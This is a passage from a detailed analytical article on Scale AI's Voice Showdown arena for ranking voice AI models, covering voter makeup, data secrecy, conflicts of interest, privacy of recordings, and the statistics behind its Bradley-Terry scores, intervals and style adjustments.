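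Careless votes probably do less harm to the order in Voice Showdown. The Chatbot Arena data covered 64 models, many of them close together, whereas the voice leaderboards have six and eight. Purely random votes also don't favour anyone. If 10% of votes are random, a model that deserves to win 60% of its comparisons wins 59%:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59

So they bring the models' scores closer together and leave most of the order intact.

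The switch might make people vote more carefully if they are starting a long conversation and know it will happen. But it makes no difference to someone asking a final question, and anyone who dislikes the new model can presumably change back, as in the text arena. First-time voters may not know about the switch at all. Inexperienced voters were common in the text arena, where about 60% of participants had voted three times or fewer.

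The switch could make some votes less sincere. Suppose the man wants to stay with GPT Realtime but can't tell whether it gave the answer about eggs that he prefers. If ties work as they do in the text arena, he can make sure he stays with it by voting "both good" or "both bad" instead of choosing the answer he prefers.

The automatic switch may also change what people are voting on. Users are asked which response they prefer, while the switch gives them a reason to think about which model they want to talk to next. The two will agree most of the time, but Girard and colleagues have shown how much the wording of a question can matter. When they asked which agent sounded more like a real person, listeners chose Rime, one of the six systems, over an average system 68% of the time. When they asked other listeners which agent they would prefer to talk to, the figure fell to 49%.

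Letting people refuse to vote is probably a better protection against careless votes, because someone in a hurry can more easily skip than vote at random. When the text arena launched, Gu wrote that contributors could skip single comparisons or opt out altogether. The drawback is that people who skip may have different preferences from people who vote.

The closest thing to a test is in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a November 2025 post on why GPT-5 ranked so low in the text arena. The company wondered whether the cause was collecting votes in the middle of people's conversations. It asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models, and collected between 55 and 84 votes for each pairing. GPT-5 lost to 11 of the models, winning as little as 25% of the time excluding ties, and narrowly led o4-mini.

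For GPT-5, people who were deliberately testing the models agreed with people who were just using them. This is somewhat reassuring about votes cast during conversations, although it covers only one text model. It is weak evidence about the effect of the switch, because the two groups differed in their purpose and prompts as well as in what followed the vote. Scale could test that effect by turning the switch off for a random group of users and checking whether they vote faster, choose a tie less often or prefer different models.

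Moving users to the winner also affects later comparisons. If the man switches to the opponent, that model becomes his in-flow model and will be part of any further comparison in the conversation. Models that win often therefore gain users and more chances to be compared, which adds to the imbalance that the sampling formula was meant to reduce.

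## Who votes, what they ask and who controls the data

Most of the people who can vote are annotators whom Scale pays to write, rate and correct training data. By the launch, Scale had opened ChatLab to more than 500,000 of them, and about 300,000 had sent it at least one prompt, according to VentureBeat. Gu and colleagues count over 29 million prompts in total, or nearly 100 per user. These figures include both typed and spoken prompts, and the number of people who have voted on voice models is not public.

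Scale doesn't pay text or voice users for voting, but it gives them free access to the models. When the text arena launched, Gu told Bloomberg that taking part was "voluntary and unpaid" and that contributors saw it as a perk, since the models would otherwise cost them hundreds of dollars a month.

Scale also opened a public waitlist for ChatLab on 20 March 2026, but does not appear to have announced general access since. In early September, the front page of Scale Labs, the company's research site, still showed the text ranking but had nothing on ChatLab or voice.

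### The annotators

The best available description of these voters comes from the text arena. In September 2025, its users had a median age of 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America, a fifth in Europe and 8.6% in Africa. Scale AI also reported that 88.6% had a college degree, but this is probably too high because its "college" category, which it assigned from résumés, included students who had not yet graduated.

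Users with fewer than 20 comparisons each cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts could not have decided the ranking.

Gosai and colleagues give no such breakdown for voice, where it would matter more than for text because a speaker's age and accent affect how a question sounds. If voice users resemble text users, the rankings are weak evidence of how well models understand people over 55. The rankings provide no evidence about children, since Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for contributors restricts its services to adults.

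Many of the voters judge AI answers for a living, which also makes them unusual. They may notice faults that other people would miss, or bring habits from that work, such as rewarding thoroughness.

Some of Scale's voters were hobbyists, which weakens the contrast Gu drew between them and the hobbyists on other leaderboards. The 2025 votes came from Playground, a chat application for Scale's contributors that may be ChatLab under an earlier name. Outlier, the Scale platform where many of the annotators work, invited them in *Introducing Playground* to push models to their limits. One challenge was to talk an AI salesman out of his sales pitch, and another was to make a model say "chicken" without asking it to. Players earned points and could compare their scores. Many people presumably ignored the games and used Playground for ordinary tasks.

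### The prompts

English accounts for 65% of voice comparisons, almost exactly its share in the text arena. The other 35% is spread over about 60 languages, including Spanish, Arabic, Japanese, Portuguese, Hindi and French. A model can therefore do badly in most of the world's languages and still have a respectable overall score. If it wins 60% of its comparisons in English and only 35% in other languages, it wins 51% overall:

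0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The less common languages will also have few votes. Indonesian made up 1.2% of prompts in the text arena. At that share, 10,000 voice comparisons would include 120 in Indonesian. Even if all 120 were S2S, each of the 15 possible model pairings would get an average of only eight.

Half of the spoken prompts last 11 seconds or less, and three-quarters last under 20. At an ordinary pace, 11 seconds is about 27 words, which is enough for a question and a little background. A few prompts run past 40 seconds, usually because the speaker is describing a situation in detail. Scale never offers comparisons for speech shorter than five seconds, so the typical spoken message to ChatLab is probably shorter than these figures suggest.

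Over half of the comparisons come after the first turn of a conversation. Some come after the twentieth, in chats that people have returned to over several sessions. A test of single questions would not cover these later turns.

Users mostly ask about everyday subjects. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts in the text arena, but no technical task reaches 3% in the voice arena, perhaps because few people want to dictate code.

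Scale AI calls 81% of its voice prompts conversational or open-ended, and its definitions for the text arena partly clarify what that covers. There, an "open" question, such as "What are the benefits of exercise?", needs a longer answer, while a "closed" question has a one-word answer. If Scale sorted spoken prompts the same way, the 81% excludes questions like "Who wrote *Emma*?" But Scale defines open questions as factual, so answers to them can still be wrong.

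### What everyday prompts reward

Casual conversations reveal little about how well a model handles hard problems. In the text arena, Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to improve their overall ranking.

GPT-5 ranked lower when it was set to reason more. OpenAI lets users set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and Scale AI ranked all three settings in November 2025. It ranked them with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as an answer's length and formatting. It also ranked the models separately on coding prompts and on all other prompts.

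| GPT-5's reasoning effort | With style control (22 entries) | Without style control (22 entries) | Coding prompts (18 entries) | Other prompts (18 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Medium | 19 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| High | 21 | 20 | 18 | 17 |

Scale AI describes the decline as the same with or without style control. That is slightly too strong, because low and medium effort tie without style control. High effort still ranks last of the three in every column, although other benchmarks suggested it should rank first. GPT-5 Chat, which does not reason before answering, tied for first place when style control was applied.

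The everyday prompts can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 at high effort came last of all 18 entries on coding prompts, where the extra effort should have helped. Scale AI points out that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for programming work done through its API, and that coding questions in a chat may not represent that work well. Even so, voters probably disliked something about the way GPT-5 answered, whatever they had asked.

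The Claude result is therefore the better guide to how the mix of prompts affects scores. Voice Showdown has even fewer technical prompts, so solving hard problems should raise a model's score even less. It doesn't penalise reasoning models as such, since the two Gemini 3 models that lead Dictate are reasoning models. But someone choosing a voice model to explain tax law or debug a program would learn little from the overall score.

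### Scale's rules and the case against arenas

Scale AI published a set of rules with the text arena:

- Only verified users can vote, and each person can have only one account.
- The public leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available.
- Each model's score stays up for at least 30 days, and Scale announces a removal at least 30 days ahead, with a countdown on the leaderboard.
- Scale gives the votes behind the rankings to no outside party.
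- Scale also withholds data from a "substantially similar distribution" until they are 60 days old.

The rules probably apply to voice too. In April 2026, Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* web page still referred readers to the text report and had no separate policy for voice.

Several of the rules address criticisms that Singh and colleagues made of Chatbot Arena five months earlier. They analysed two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that a few large companies could test unreleased models privately and publish only the best score. Meta, for example, tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

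Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. If a company enters 27 identical models and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will, by chance, be about 20 points too high on average.

Scale's second rule keeps unreleased variants off the public leaderboard but doesn't stop Scale from collecting votes on unlisted models. Scale did this openly for GPT-5's low and high settings, which it tested "on a temporary, experimental basis". If a developer could test unreleased voice models this way, it could choose the one that performed best before release, and only that one would appear on the leaderboard. There is no sign that Scale has offered this, but it could easily write a rule against it.

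The notice period addresses another complaint more fully. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had silently dropped 205 of the 243 models, but its official list of retired models had 47.

The 60-day rule is weaker. It stops developers from training on the latest prompts, but they can wait, and the way people talk to an assistant hardly changes in two months. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions taken from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain was on a fixed test rather than in live votes, but it suggests that older arena data can still help developers rank higher.

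Whatever Scale does with the votes, developers of closed models also see some of the prompts, because Scale has to send prompts to them to get answers. Scale runs the open models itself, so their developers receive no prompts. Singh and colleagues described a similar imbalance on Chatbot Arena. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

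Most of that study's researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models in Chatbot Arena and thought it was getting too few comparisons. They disclose this, and their counts of models and comparisons come largely from public records, so readers don't need to trust Cohere to accept them.

Dishonest voting is a separate problem. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated it using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could be enough to raise a model's rank. Scale AI accepts that its text arena could be manipulated.

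Voice Showdown is harder to manipulate than Chatbot Arena in one respect, because users can't request a comparison. Comparisons appear on fewer than one in 20 voice prompts, so a person would have to speak to ChatLab at least 2,000 times to cast 100 votes. However, Voice Showdown has far fewer votes, so each dishonest one distorts the rankings more. Models are also easier to recognise by their voices than by their prose.

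Identity checks help only if the person using an account is the one who opened it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on social media offering to buy and sell Outlier accounts, mostly so that workers in poorer countries could earn European or American wages. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. AlgorithmWatch did not report any interference with rankings. But if someone in Nairobi uses an account from Madrid, Scale will record the votes as coming from Spain, which could distort its rankings of models by country.

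### What secrecy costs

Keeping the votes secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Singh and colleagues could audit Chatbot Arena because its organisers had released large sets of votes. Min and colleagues also used public votes, which can help people find weaknesses or exploit them.

Nobody outside Scale can do a similar audit of Voice Showdown. Outsiders can't recalculate the scores, find out how often each pair of models was compared, or see whether a few people cast most of the votes in a particular language.

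Scale could publish a table of wins, losses and ties for each pair of models without giving developers anything to train on. The table would need only 15 rows for S2S and 28 for Dictate, and it would contain no prompts, recordings or users' names. Anyone could then estimate the basic scores and see which pairs had few votes. To check whether the votes were honest, an independent auditor would also need access to the accounts.

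### Scale's customers and its part-owner

Outside checks would matter more here than for a university project, because Scale sells data to companies it ranks. Outlier advertises that its contributors train AI for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI and Microsoft had models on the launch lists. According to AlgorithmWatch, documents indicate that Google is also an Outlier client.

The arena can bring Scale AI business. Gosai and colleagues analyse each voice separately to produce "tailored insights for model providers", and they write that the recordings help to guide "tailored data collection". They find that noisy recordings lead to more misunderstandings and suggest that more varied training data, which Scale AI sells, could help.

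A developer that bought the analysis, along with data to address the faults it found, would probably do better in later rankings. Its model might well improve for ordinary users too, but its rivals would not have had the same help, and readers of the leaderboard would not know. The promise to withhold votes doesn't cover analysis of those votes. It is unclear whether every developer gets this analysis, or whether developers have to pay for it.

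So far, Scale does not seem to have favored its customers. It published an article about GPT-5's poor ranking, and OpenAI's newest voice model came last in S2S at launch. This is only modestly reassuring, because a company that sells training data also benefits when its customers learn that their models need more of it.

Meta is a Scale customer and owns 49% of the company, a stake it acquired by investing $14.3 billion in 2025. Scale's founder left to run Meta's superintelligence lab. No Meta model was on either voice list at launch, but Scale had already ranked Meta's Llama 4 Maverick against competitors for text, where it shared last place among the 13 entries in the first text table.

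Meta owns 49% of Scale, so the conflict of interest would become direct if Scale ranked a Meta voice model. Meta could also gain access to the votes, since Scale promises to keep them from "outside parties" but its rules leave open whether Meta is one.

### The recordings

When the man in his kitchen asks his chosen OpenAI model about eggs, ChatLab has to send the question to a second model too. If that model is Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio, a recording of his voice goes to Google, which he did not choose. If voice comparisons work like those in the text arena, Google also receives the earlier part of the conversation.

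Scale AI's privacy rules for the text arena don't fit speech very well. Under them, software removes names, contact details and other identifying information from messages before anyone analyses them, and no researcher reads the originals. But removing a name from a transcript leaves it in the recording, and the voice itself can identify the speaker.

Another rule allows Scale to report results only for groups of at least 100 users, which protects speakers of rare languages. If Scale applies the rule to voice, some of the 60 languages will never have published results of their own.

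Gosai and colleagues do not discuss consent to recording or how long Scale keeps the audio. They describe a "raw corpus" that they can analyse for accent, speaking rate, hesitations and background noise, so Scale must keep the recordings, or at least detailed measurements from them, for some time after the conversation.

The contributor privacy policy is more specific, although it does not name ChatLab. In it, Scale AI says that users' submissions may include characteristics of their voices, which some countries' laws treat as biometric data. The company may share users' content with customers if the content relates to a customer's task or to an AI model. That wording seems broad enough to include a spoken question to a chatbot. Scale AI may keep facial measurements and similar data from identity checks for up to two years after a person last uses the service, but the policy sets no fixed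 limit for other recordings. Users may be able to have their data deleted, depending on where they live.

Outlier told Playground users who reached their monthly message limit that they could get more messages by opting into a programme called "Data Training". The name suggests that opting in allowed their conversations to be used for training. If ChatLab has a similar setting, users would need to know whether it covers recordings of their voices or only the transcripts.

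## How votes become scores, and the launch rankings

Scale publishes one score per model on each leaderboard. When a user prefers one model's answer to another's, the vote slightly raises the preferred model's score relative to the other's, by an amount that depends on all the other votes.

### Strengths and odds

Scale calculates the scores with the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on the "playing strengths" of competitors. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

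Each model has a strength γ, which is a positive number. Its chance of beating another model is its share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1, so it wins three times out of four.

Under this model, odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. An arena can therefore rank two voice models that have rarely been compared directly.

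Scale uses the natural logarithm of the strength, β = ln γ, which turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Only the difference between the two values matters. Adding 10 to every model's β would leave every predicted win rate the same.

### Fitting the strengths to the votes

Scale estimates the models' strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. For example, if there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, its estimated odds of winning are 60 to 40, and the estimated difference in β is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

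With three or more models, there is usually no perfect fit. Suppose A, B and C meet 100 times in each pairing. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by 60 to 40 as well. The first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, but it won only 60%. Maximum likelihood settles on a compromise:

| Pair | Actual win rate of the first model | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
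| A–B | 60% | 57% |
| B–C | 60% | 57% |
| A–C | 60% | 63% |

All three fitted rates differ from the observed ones, but they give each model the correct total number of wins. For example, A won 120 of its 200 comparisons, and the fitted rates also give it 120. The method reproduces each model's total wins, but not necessarily its results against any one opponent.

A tie counts as half a win for each model. If model A wins 50 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 30, its win rate counts as 65%. Without the ties, it would be 71%, so frequent ties bring two models' scores closer together. "Both good" and "both bad" votes count the same, so two models that misunderstood a question get the same credit as two that answered it well.

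Ties made up 20.4% of the 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons that Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues analysed in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The team tried methods that give ties their own probability, for example by assuming that voters declare a tie whenever the difference between two models falls below some threshold. Letting this threshold vary between pairs fitted the votes much better than using the same one for all. However, the rankings from all the methods were highly correlated, and the top chatbots barely changed rank. Counting ties as half-wins therefore probably distorts Voice Showdown's implied win rates more than its rankings.

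### The anchor and the 400-point scale

Only the differences between scores matter, so Scale fixes one model's score and sets the others relative to it. It sets Qwen 3 Omni at 1000 on both leaderboards. Gosai and colleagues chose this model because it is competitive, has open weights and works in both modes. Open weights let Scale keep running the same version. The developer of a closed model could update it without notice, which would shift every other model's score.

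Scale then converts the strengths to chess-style points. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) give the usual formula in *Ranking Unraveled*, a comparison of ranking methods. If R is a player's rating,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Smaller leads are less impressive than they may look:

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
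| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Scale AI may not use this formula. In its report on the text arena, it writes only that it adjusts the coefficients "using a scaling factor of 400". If it simply multiplies β by 400, a 400-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% win rate. The chess formula is more likely, since Scale calls the results Elo ratings.

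The name is slightly misleading, though. In the original Elo system, a player's rating changes after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. The Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

Daynauth and colleagues compared the two methods on about 245,000 Chatbot Arena votes. They checked whether, when model A had beaten B and B had beaten C, the final ranking kept the three in that order. Bradley-Terry's ranking did so for 77% of these groups and Elo's for 68%. But Elo was better at predicting votes that weren't used to calculate the scores, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions to uneven data, since some models had over 30 times as many comparisons as others. The two methods predicted equally well on a second set of votes, where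 every model had about the same number.

### The rankings of 18 March 2026

These baseline scores are corrected for the order of the answers but not for their length or formatting. The last column uses the chess formula.

**Dictate**

| Rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Implied win rate against Qwen 3 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1073 | 1063–1082 | 60% |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1068 | 1058–1080 | 60% |
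| 3 | GPT-4o Audio | 1019 | 1009–1029 | 53% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 984–1015 | – |
| 5 | Voxtral Small | 925 | 899–949 | 39% |
| 5 | Gemma 3n | 918 | 900–932 | 38% |
| 7 | GPT Realtime | 875 | 863–888 | 33% |
| 8 | Phi-4 Multimodal | 729 | 705–758 | 17% |

**Speech-to-speech**

| Rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Implied win rate against Qwen 3 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1048–1072 | 59% |
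| 1 | GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1044–1071 | 58% |
| 3 | Grok Voice | 1024 | 1012–1036 | 53% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 986–1015 | – |
| 5 | GPT Realtime | 962 | 949–972 | 45% |
| 6 | GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 911–935 | 39% |

The largest gap on either list is the 344 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Phi-4 Multimodal in Dictate. The expected win rate for Gemini is

1 / (1 + 10^(−344/400)) ≈ 0.88

so Phi-4 should still win about one comparison in eight. If Scale multiplies β by 400 instead, Gemini should win only 70%.

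At the top of the S2S rankings, one point separates Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio from GPT-4o Audio, which implies a win rate of 50.1% for the leader. Confirming such a small lead from direct comparisons alone would take more than 450,000 votes.

The S2S models are much closer in score than the Dictate models. First and last place are 140 points apart in S2S, so the leader should beat the last-placed model about 69% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

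Scores on the Dictate and S2S leaderboards aren't comparable, even though both use Qwen 3 Omni as the anchor. GPT-4o Audio has 1019 points in Dictate and 1059 in S2S, which means its lead over Qwen is larger in S2S. That could be entirely because Qwen is worse at speaking than at writing, so the scores don't show that GPT-4o Audio speaks better than it writes.

### Intervals and shared ranks

Scale calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. With 9,000 votes, for example, a computer draws 9,000 times at random, putting each vote back after drawing it, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It then fits new scores to this sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's scores form its interval. In simulations, Chiang and colleagues got nearly identical results from bootstrapping and a common formula for such intervals.

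The intervals show how much the scores might vary by chance, depending on who voted and on what. They don't cover errors in the Bradley-Terry model or differences between ChatLab's users and other people. Daynauth and colleagues make a similar point about Chatbot Arena, where an interval of about ±2 points didn't guarantee good predictions of results against new opponents.

Qwen 3 Omni has an interval even though Scale fixed its score at 1000. If Scale had fixed the score in every bootstrap sample, the interval would have no width. Scale probably measures each model's uncertainty relative to the whole field, then shifts all the scores so that Qwen 3 Omni's is 1000.

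Scale uses the intervals to assign ranks:

rank = 1 + the number of models that are clearly ahead

One model is clearly ahead of another if its score is higher and their intervals don't overlap. No model is clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio or GPT-4o Audio, so both rank first in S2S. Grok Voice ranks third because both are clearly ahead of it; even GPT-4o Audio's interval starts at 1044, above the top of Grok's at 1036. Qwen 3 Omni also ranks third because its interval, which reaches 1015, overlaps Grok's, which starts at 1012.

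The rule can place a model higher than its score alone would. In the first text ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth even though six models had higher scores, because only three of them were clearly ahead.

The rule is also cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is unlikely to be luck. If we treat the errors in the two scores as independent, the margin of error on Grok's lead over Qwen is about

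√(12² + 15²) ≈ 19 points

Grok leads by 24 points, so it should probably be ranked third on its own. GPT-4o Audio's 19-point lead over Qwen in Dictate is harder to judge because the margin of error is about 18.

Some descriptions of the launch results don't reflect the shared ranks. VentureBeat gave GPT-4o Audio "a clear third place" in Dictate and put Qwen fourth in both modes. Gosai and colleagues write that GPT-4o Audio is alone in its tier in Dictate, but their table shows it sharing third place with Qwen.

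### How many votes there were

Scale has not published the number of votes, but the widths of the intervals allow a rough estimate. Between evenly matched models, a difference of one percentage point in the win rate is worth about seven points on the chess scale. The S2S intervals extend about 12.6 points either way on average, which is about 1.8 percentage points. Measuring a win rate of 50% that precisely takes about 2,900 votes:

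1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,900) ≈ 0.018

Six models were in 2,900 comparisons each, and every comparison involves two models, so there were about 8,700 in total. The same calculation for Dictate gives about 11,000.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, which ranks voice models by blind comparisons of live conversations, provides a check. Most of its intervals extend about 27 points either way, with around 750 samples per model. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many votes, so Voice Showdown's S2S intervals would need about 3,400 comparisons per model, or 10,000 in total. This is probably too high, because Artificial Analysis gives its anchor an interval of zero, which shifts the anchor's uncertainty to the other models and widens their intervals. Allowing for this could halve the total to about 5,000.

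The S2S ranking therefore probably rests on between 5,000 and 10,000 votes, and the Dictate ranking on a similar number or slightly more. These estimates fit the "thousands of blind comparisons" in Scale's launch announcement. They also support the idea that Scale uses the chess formula. If Scale multiplied β by 400 instead, intervals this narrow would require over five times as many votes, and Scale would presumably have advertised tens of thousands.

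The intervals also suggest that some models got far more votes than others. Gemini 3 Pro's interval extends about 10 points either way and Voxtral Small's about 25, so Gemini was probably in about seven times as many comparisons.

### The two GPT Realtime models

One result Scale reports is a good test of the scores. GPT Realtime has 962 points in S2S, and its successor, GPT Realtime 1.5, has 920. A 42-point lead means the older model should win 56% of their direct comparisons, but Gosai and colleagues report that the newer model loses "roughly three out of four".

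A win rate of 75% would correspond to a lead of 191 points. Uncertainty in the scores can't explain the difference, because even the most favourable ends of the two intervals, 972 and 911, imply only 59%. If Scale multiplies β by 400, the mismatch is larger, since 42 points would then imply 53%. Correcting for length and formatting doesn't explain it either, because the gap between the two models is still 42 points afterwards.

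A Bradley-Terry ranking may not match every pair's win rate. Six models form 15 pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model has only five free numbers to fit their win rates (six strengths, minus one because only differences count). It can't represent a voice model that does unusually well or badly against one opponent. Fang and colleagues describe a rule that all its predictions must obey: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates.

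Four S2S models rank above GPT Realtime. If GPT Realtime beats its successor 75% of the time, each of those four should beat the successor at least that often, but the published scores imply win rates between 61% and 69%.

The direct results would also have a surprising consequence if every pair of models had met equally often. Because the fit reproduces each model's total wins, we can work out how the two models did against everyone else:

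| | GPT Realtime | GPT Realtime 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate implied by the scores | 43% | 36% |
| Win rate against each other, as reported | 75% | 25% |
| Average against the other four models | 35% | 39% |

The two models were probably compared with each other much less often than average, so their direct results had little effect on the scores. Otherwise, the newer model would have done better than the older one against the other four and ranked lower only because of their direct comparisons. That is hard to believe, because Scale attributes many of the newer model's losses to mishearing users, which should hurt it against any opponent.

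If the two models rarely met, chance could explain part of the mismatch. If the true win rate were 56%, a result as extreme as 75% would be fairly unlikely after about 30 votes and very unlikely after 100. An average S2S pair probably had more than 300 votes, but some pairs may have had far fewer, since only people already talking to one of the two models can vote on that pair.

Scale AI may also have left out ties, as it did when it reported GPT-5's win rates against other text models. If 20% of comparisons were ties, a 75% win rate without them would be 70% with each tie counted as half a win. Ties alone could explain the whole mismatch only if they made up about three-quarters of comparisons.

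The result may also depend on who judged the pair. To take an invented example, suppose the newer model loses 45% of its comparisons with the older one in English and 85% in other languages. With Voice Showdown's usual mix of 65% English, it would lose 59% overall. If only a quarter of the people comparing these two models spoke English, it would lose 75%. There is no evidence that these models' users speak English less than others do. Differences in prompt length or background noise could have a similar effect.

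The similarity of the two models may also matter. If they give nearly the same answers in similar voices, but one mishears slightly more often, most voters who notice a difference will choose the other one, so a small difference in quality produces a lopsided result. Ameli and colleagues allow for this by estimating how strongly the performance of each pair of models is correlated. But if other pairs had no correlation, the correlation between the two GPT Realtime models would have to be about 0.95 for a 42-point lead to produce a 75% win rate, so similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

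Finally, when Gosai and colleagues write that the newer model loses three out of four battles "compared to its predecessor", they might mean all its battles rather than only those against GPT Realtime. But the scores imply that it lost about 64% of all its battles, so that reading doesn't fit well either. Their text and tables may also come from slightly different dates, since some of the score changes they mention differ from those in the tables by up to four points, but that difference is far too small to matter here.

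A small number of direct comparisons between the two models, some excluded ties and an unusual group of voters could together produce the mismatch. Until Scale publishes the number of direct comparisons, the order of the scores is a better guide for choosing between the two models than the size of the gap.

Scale could check how common such mismatches are with a test from *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026). The test would suit Voice Showdown because both count ties as half-wins. The researchers fit the Bradley-Terry model to some of the comparisons and use it to predict the rest. They then make the same predictions from the win rate between each pair of models. If the Bradley-Terry predictions are worse, one strength per model may not be enough to describe the results.

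### One score for all of a model's voices

In S2S, Scale pools the votes for all of a model's voices rather than giving each of the 52 model-voice pairs its own strength.

This makes the scores more precise. With 5,000 to 10,000 votes, each voice would have appeared in only about 200 to 400 comparisons. If each voice had its own score, the intervals would be roughly 35 to 50 points either way, and most would overlap with many others.

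The combined score doesn't show large differences, such as the 30-percentage-point gap in win rate between one model's best and worst voices. If those two voices won 65% and 35% of their comparisons against similar opponents, their scores would differ by about 215 points, more than the 140 points between first and last place in S2S. Users of that model could gain more from choosing the right voice than from switching to another company's model.

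Luck probably explains only a small part of the 30-point difference. Among eight or nine equally good voices with 200 to 400 comparisons each, the best would typically score about 7 to 10 points above the worst by chance. The two voices may also have faced different opponents and answered different questions, so VentureBeat overreaches in attributing the whole difference to "audio presentation".

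A model's score is an average over its voices, weighted by how often each one appeared. A developer could raise the score by removing a bad voice, without improving the model. Suppose a model has eight voices that appear equally often and win 50% of their comparisons on average, but the worst wins only 35%. Removing that voice lifts the average to 52% and raises the score by about 15 points, more than half the 24-point gap between Grok Voice and Qwen 3 Omni.

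The weights also differ from what people hear in everyday use, because comparisons exclude the user's current voice. If most GPT Realtime users keep the same default voice, that voice will be missing from most comparisons where GPT Realtime is the in-flow model and will appear mainly when GPT Realtime is the opponent. If that voice is also the model's best, the leaderboard will underestimate how much people like GPT Realtime as they normally use it.

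## Correcting the scores for length and formatting

Anything that wins votes raises the baseline scores, including length. In the text arena, Scale AI found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If these rates don't depend on which side the longer answer is on, the remaining 13% of votes were ties.

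Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 English words, which would take ten minutes to read aloud, so few spoken answers can differ in length by that much. But Gosai and colleagues report that users preferred longer, more detailed answers in both voice modes too.

Win rates like these don't show how much length itself matters. If the best models also happen to be wordy, long answers will win often even if voters don't care about length. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found a similar effect for bold text in Compar:IA, the French government's text arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival (a typical difference between two answers) had 29% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11% after adjusting for which model wrote each answer.

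### The added terms

Scale estimates the effects of style and the strengths of the models together, by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁φ₁ + γ₂φ₂))

Here φ₁ is the difference between the two answers' lengths in tokens, and φ₂ is the difference in their formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly each difference affects the vote. The baseline scores already include similar terms for the order of the answers and for the in-flow model.

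The method comes from *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. It works because no model always gives the longer answer. If Alder beats Birch 70% of the time when Alder's answer is much longer, but 50% of the time when the answers are equally long, the fit will attribute Alder's extra wins to length and give the two models the same strength.

For formatting, γ is 0.31 in Dictate and 0.07 in S2S. If two equally strong models give answers of the same length, and one answer has one unit more formatting, its chance of winning is

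Dictate: 1 / (1 + e^−0.31) ≈ 0.58

S2S: 1 / (1 + e^−0.07) ≈ 0.52

On the chess rating scale, that unit is worth about 54 points in Dictate and 12 in S2S. Formatting can affect S2S only because a transcript appears beside each recording.

Gosai and colleagues do not state what one unit is. It is more likely to be one standard deviation, as in the French study, than a single heading or list item. Ten extra list items would otherwise give an answer an implausible 96% chance of winning in Dictate. If the unit is a standard deviation, it could represent more formatting in Dictate than in S2S, and the two coefficients wouldn't be directly comparable.

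The coefficients for length are not public. Formatting was the strongest influence of this kind in Dictate, so length presumably has a smaller coefficient there. In Chatbot Arena, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no type of formatting had one above 0.031. Long answers tend to have more lists and bold text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of formatting. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) collected two rounds of votes on chat models that AI agents had trained. List items had a larger coefficient than length in the first round and a smaller one in the second.

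### The adjusted rankings
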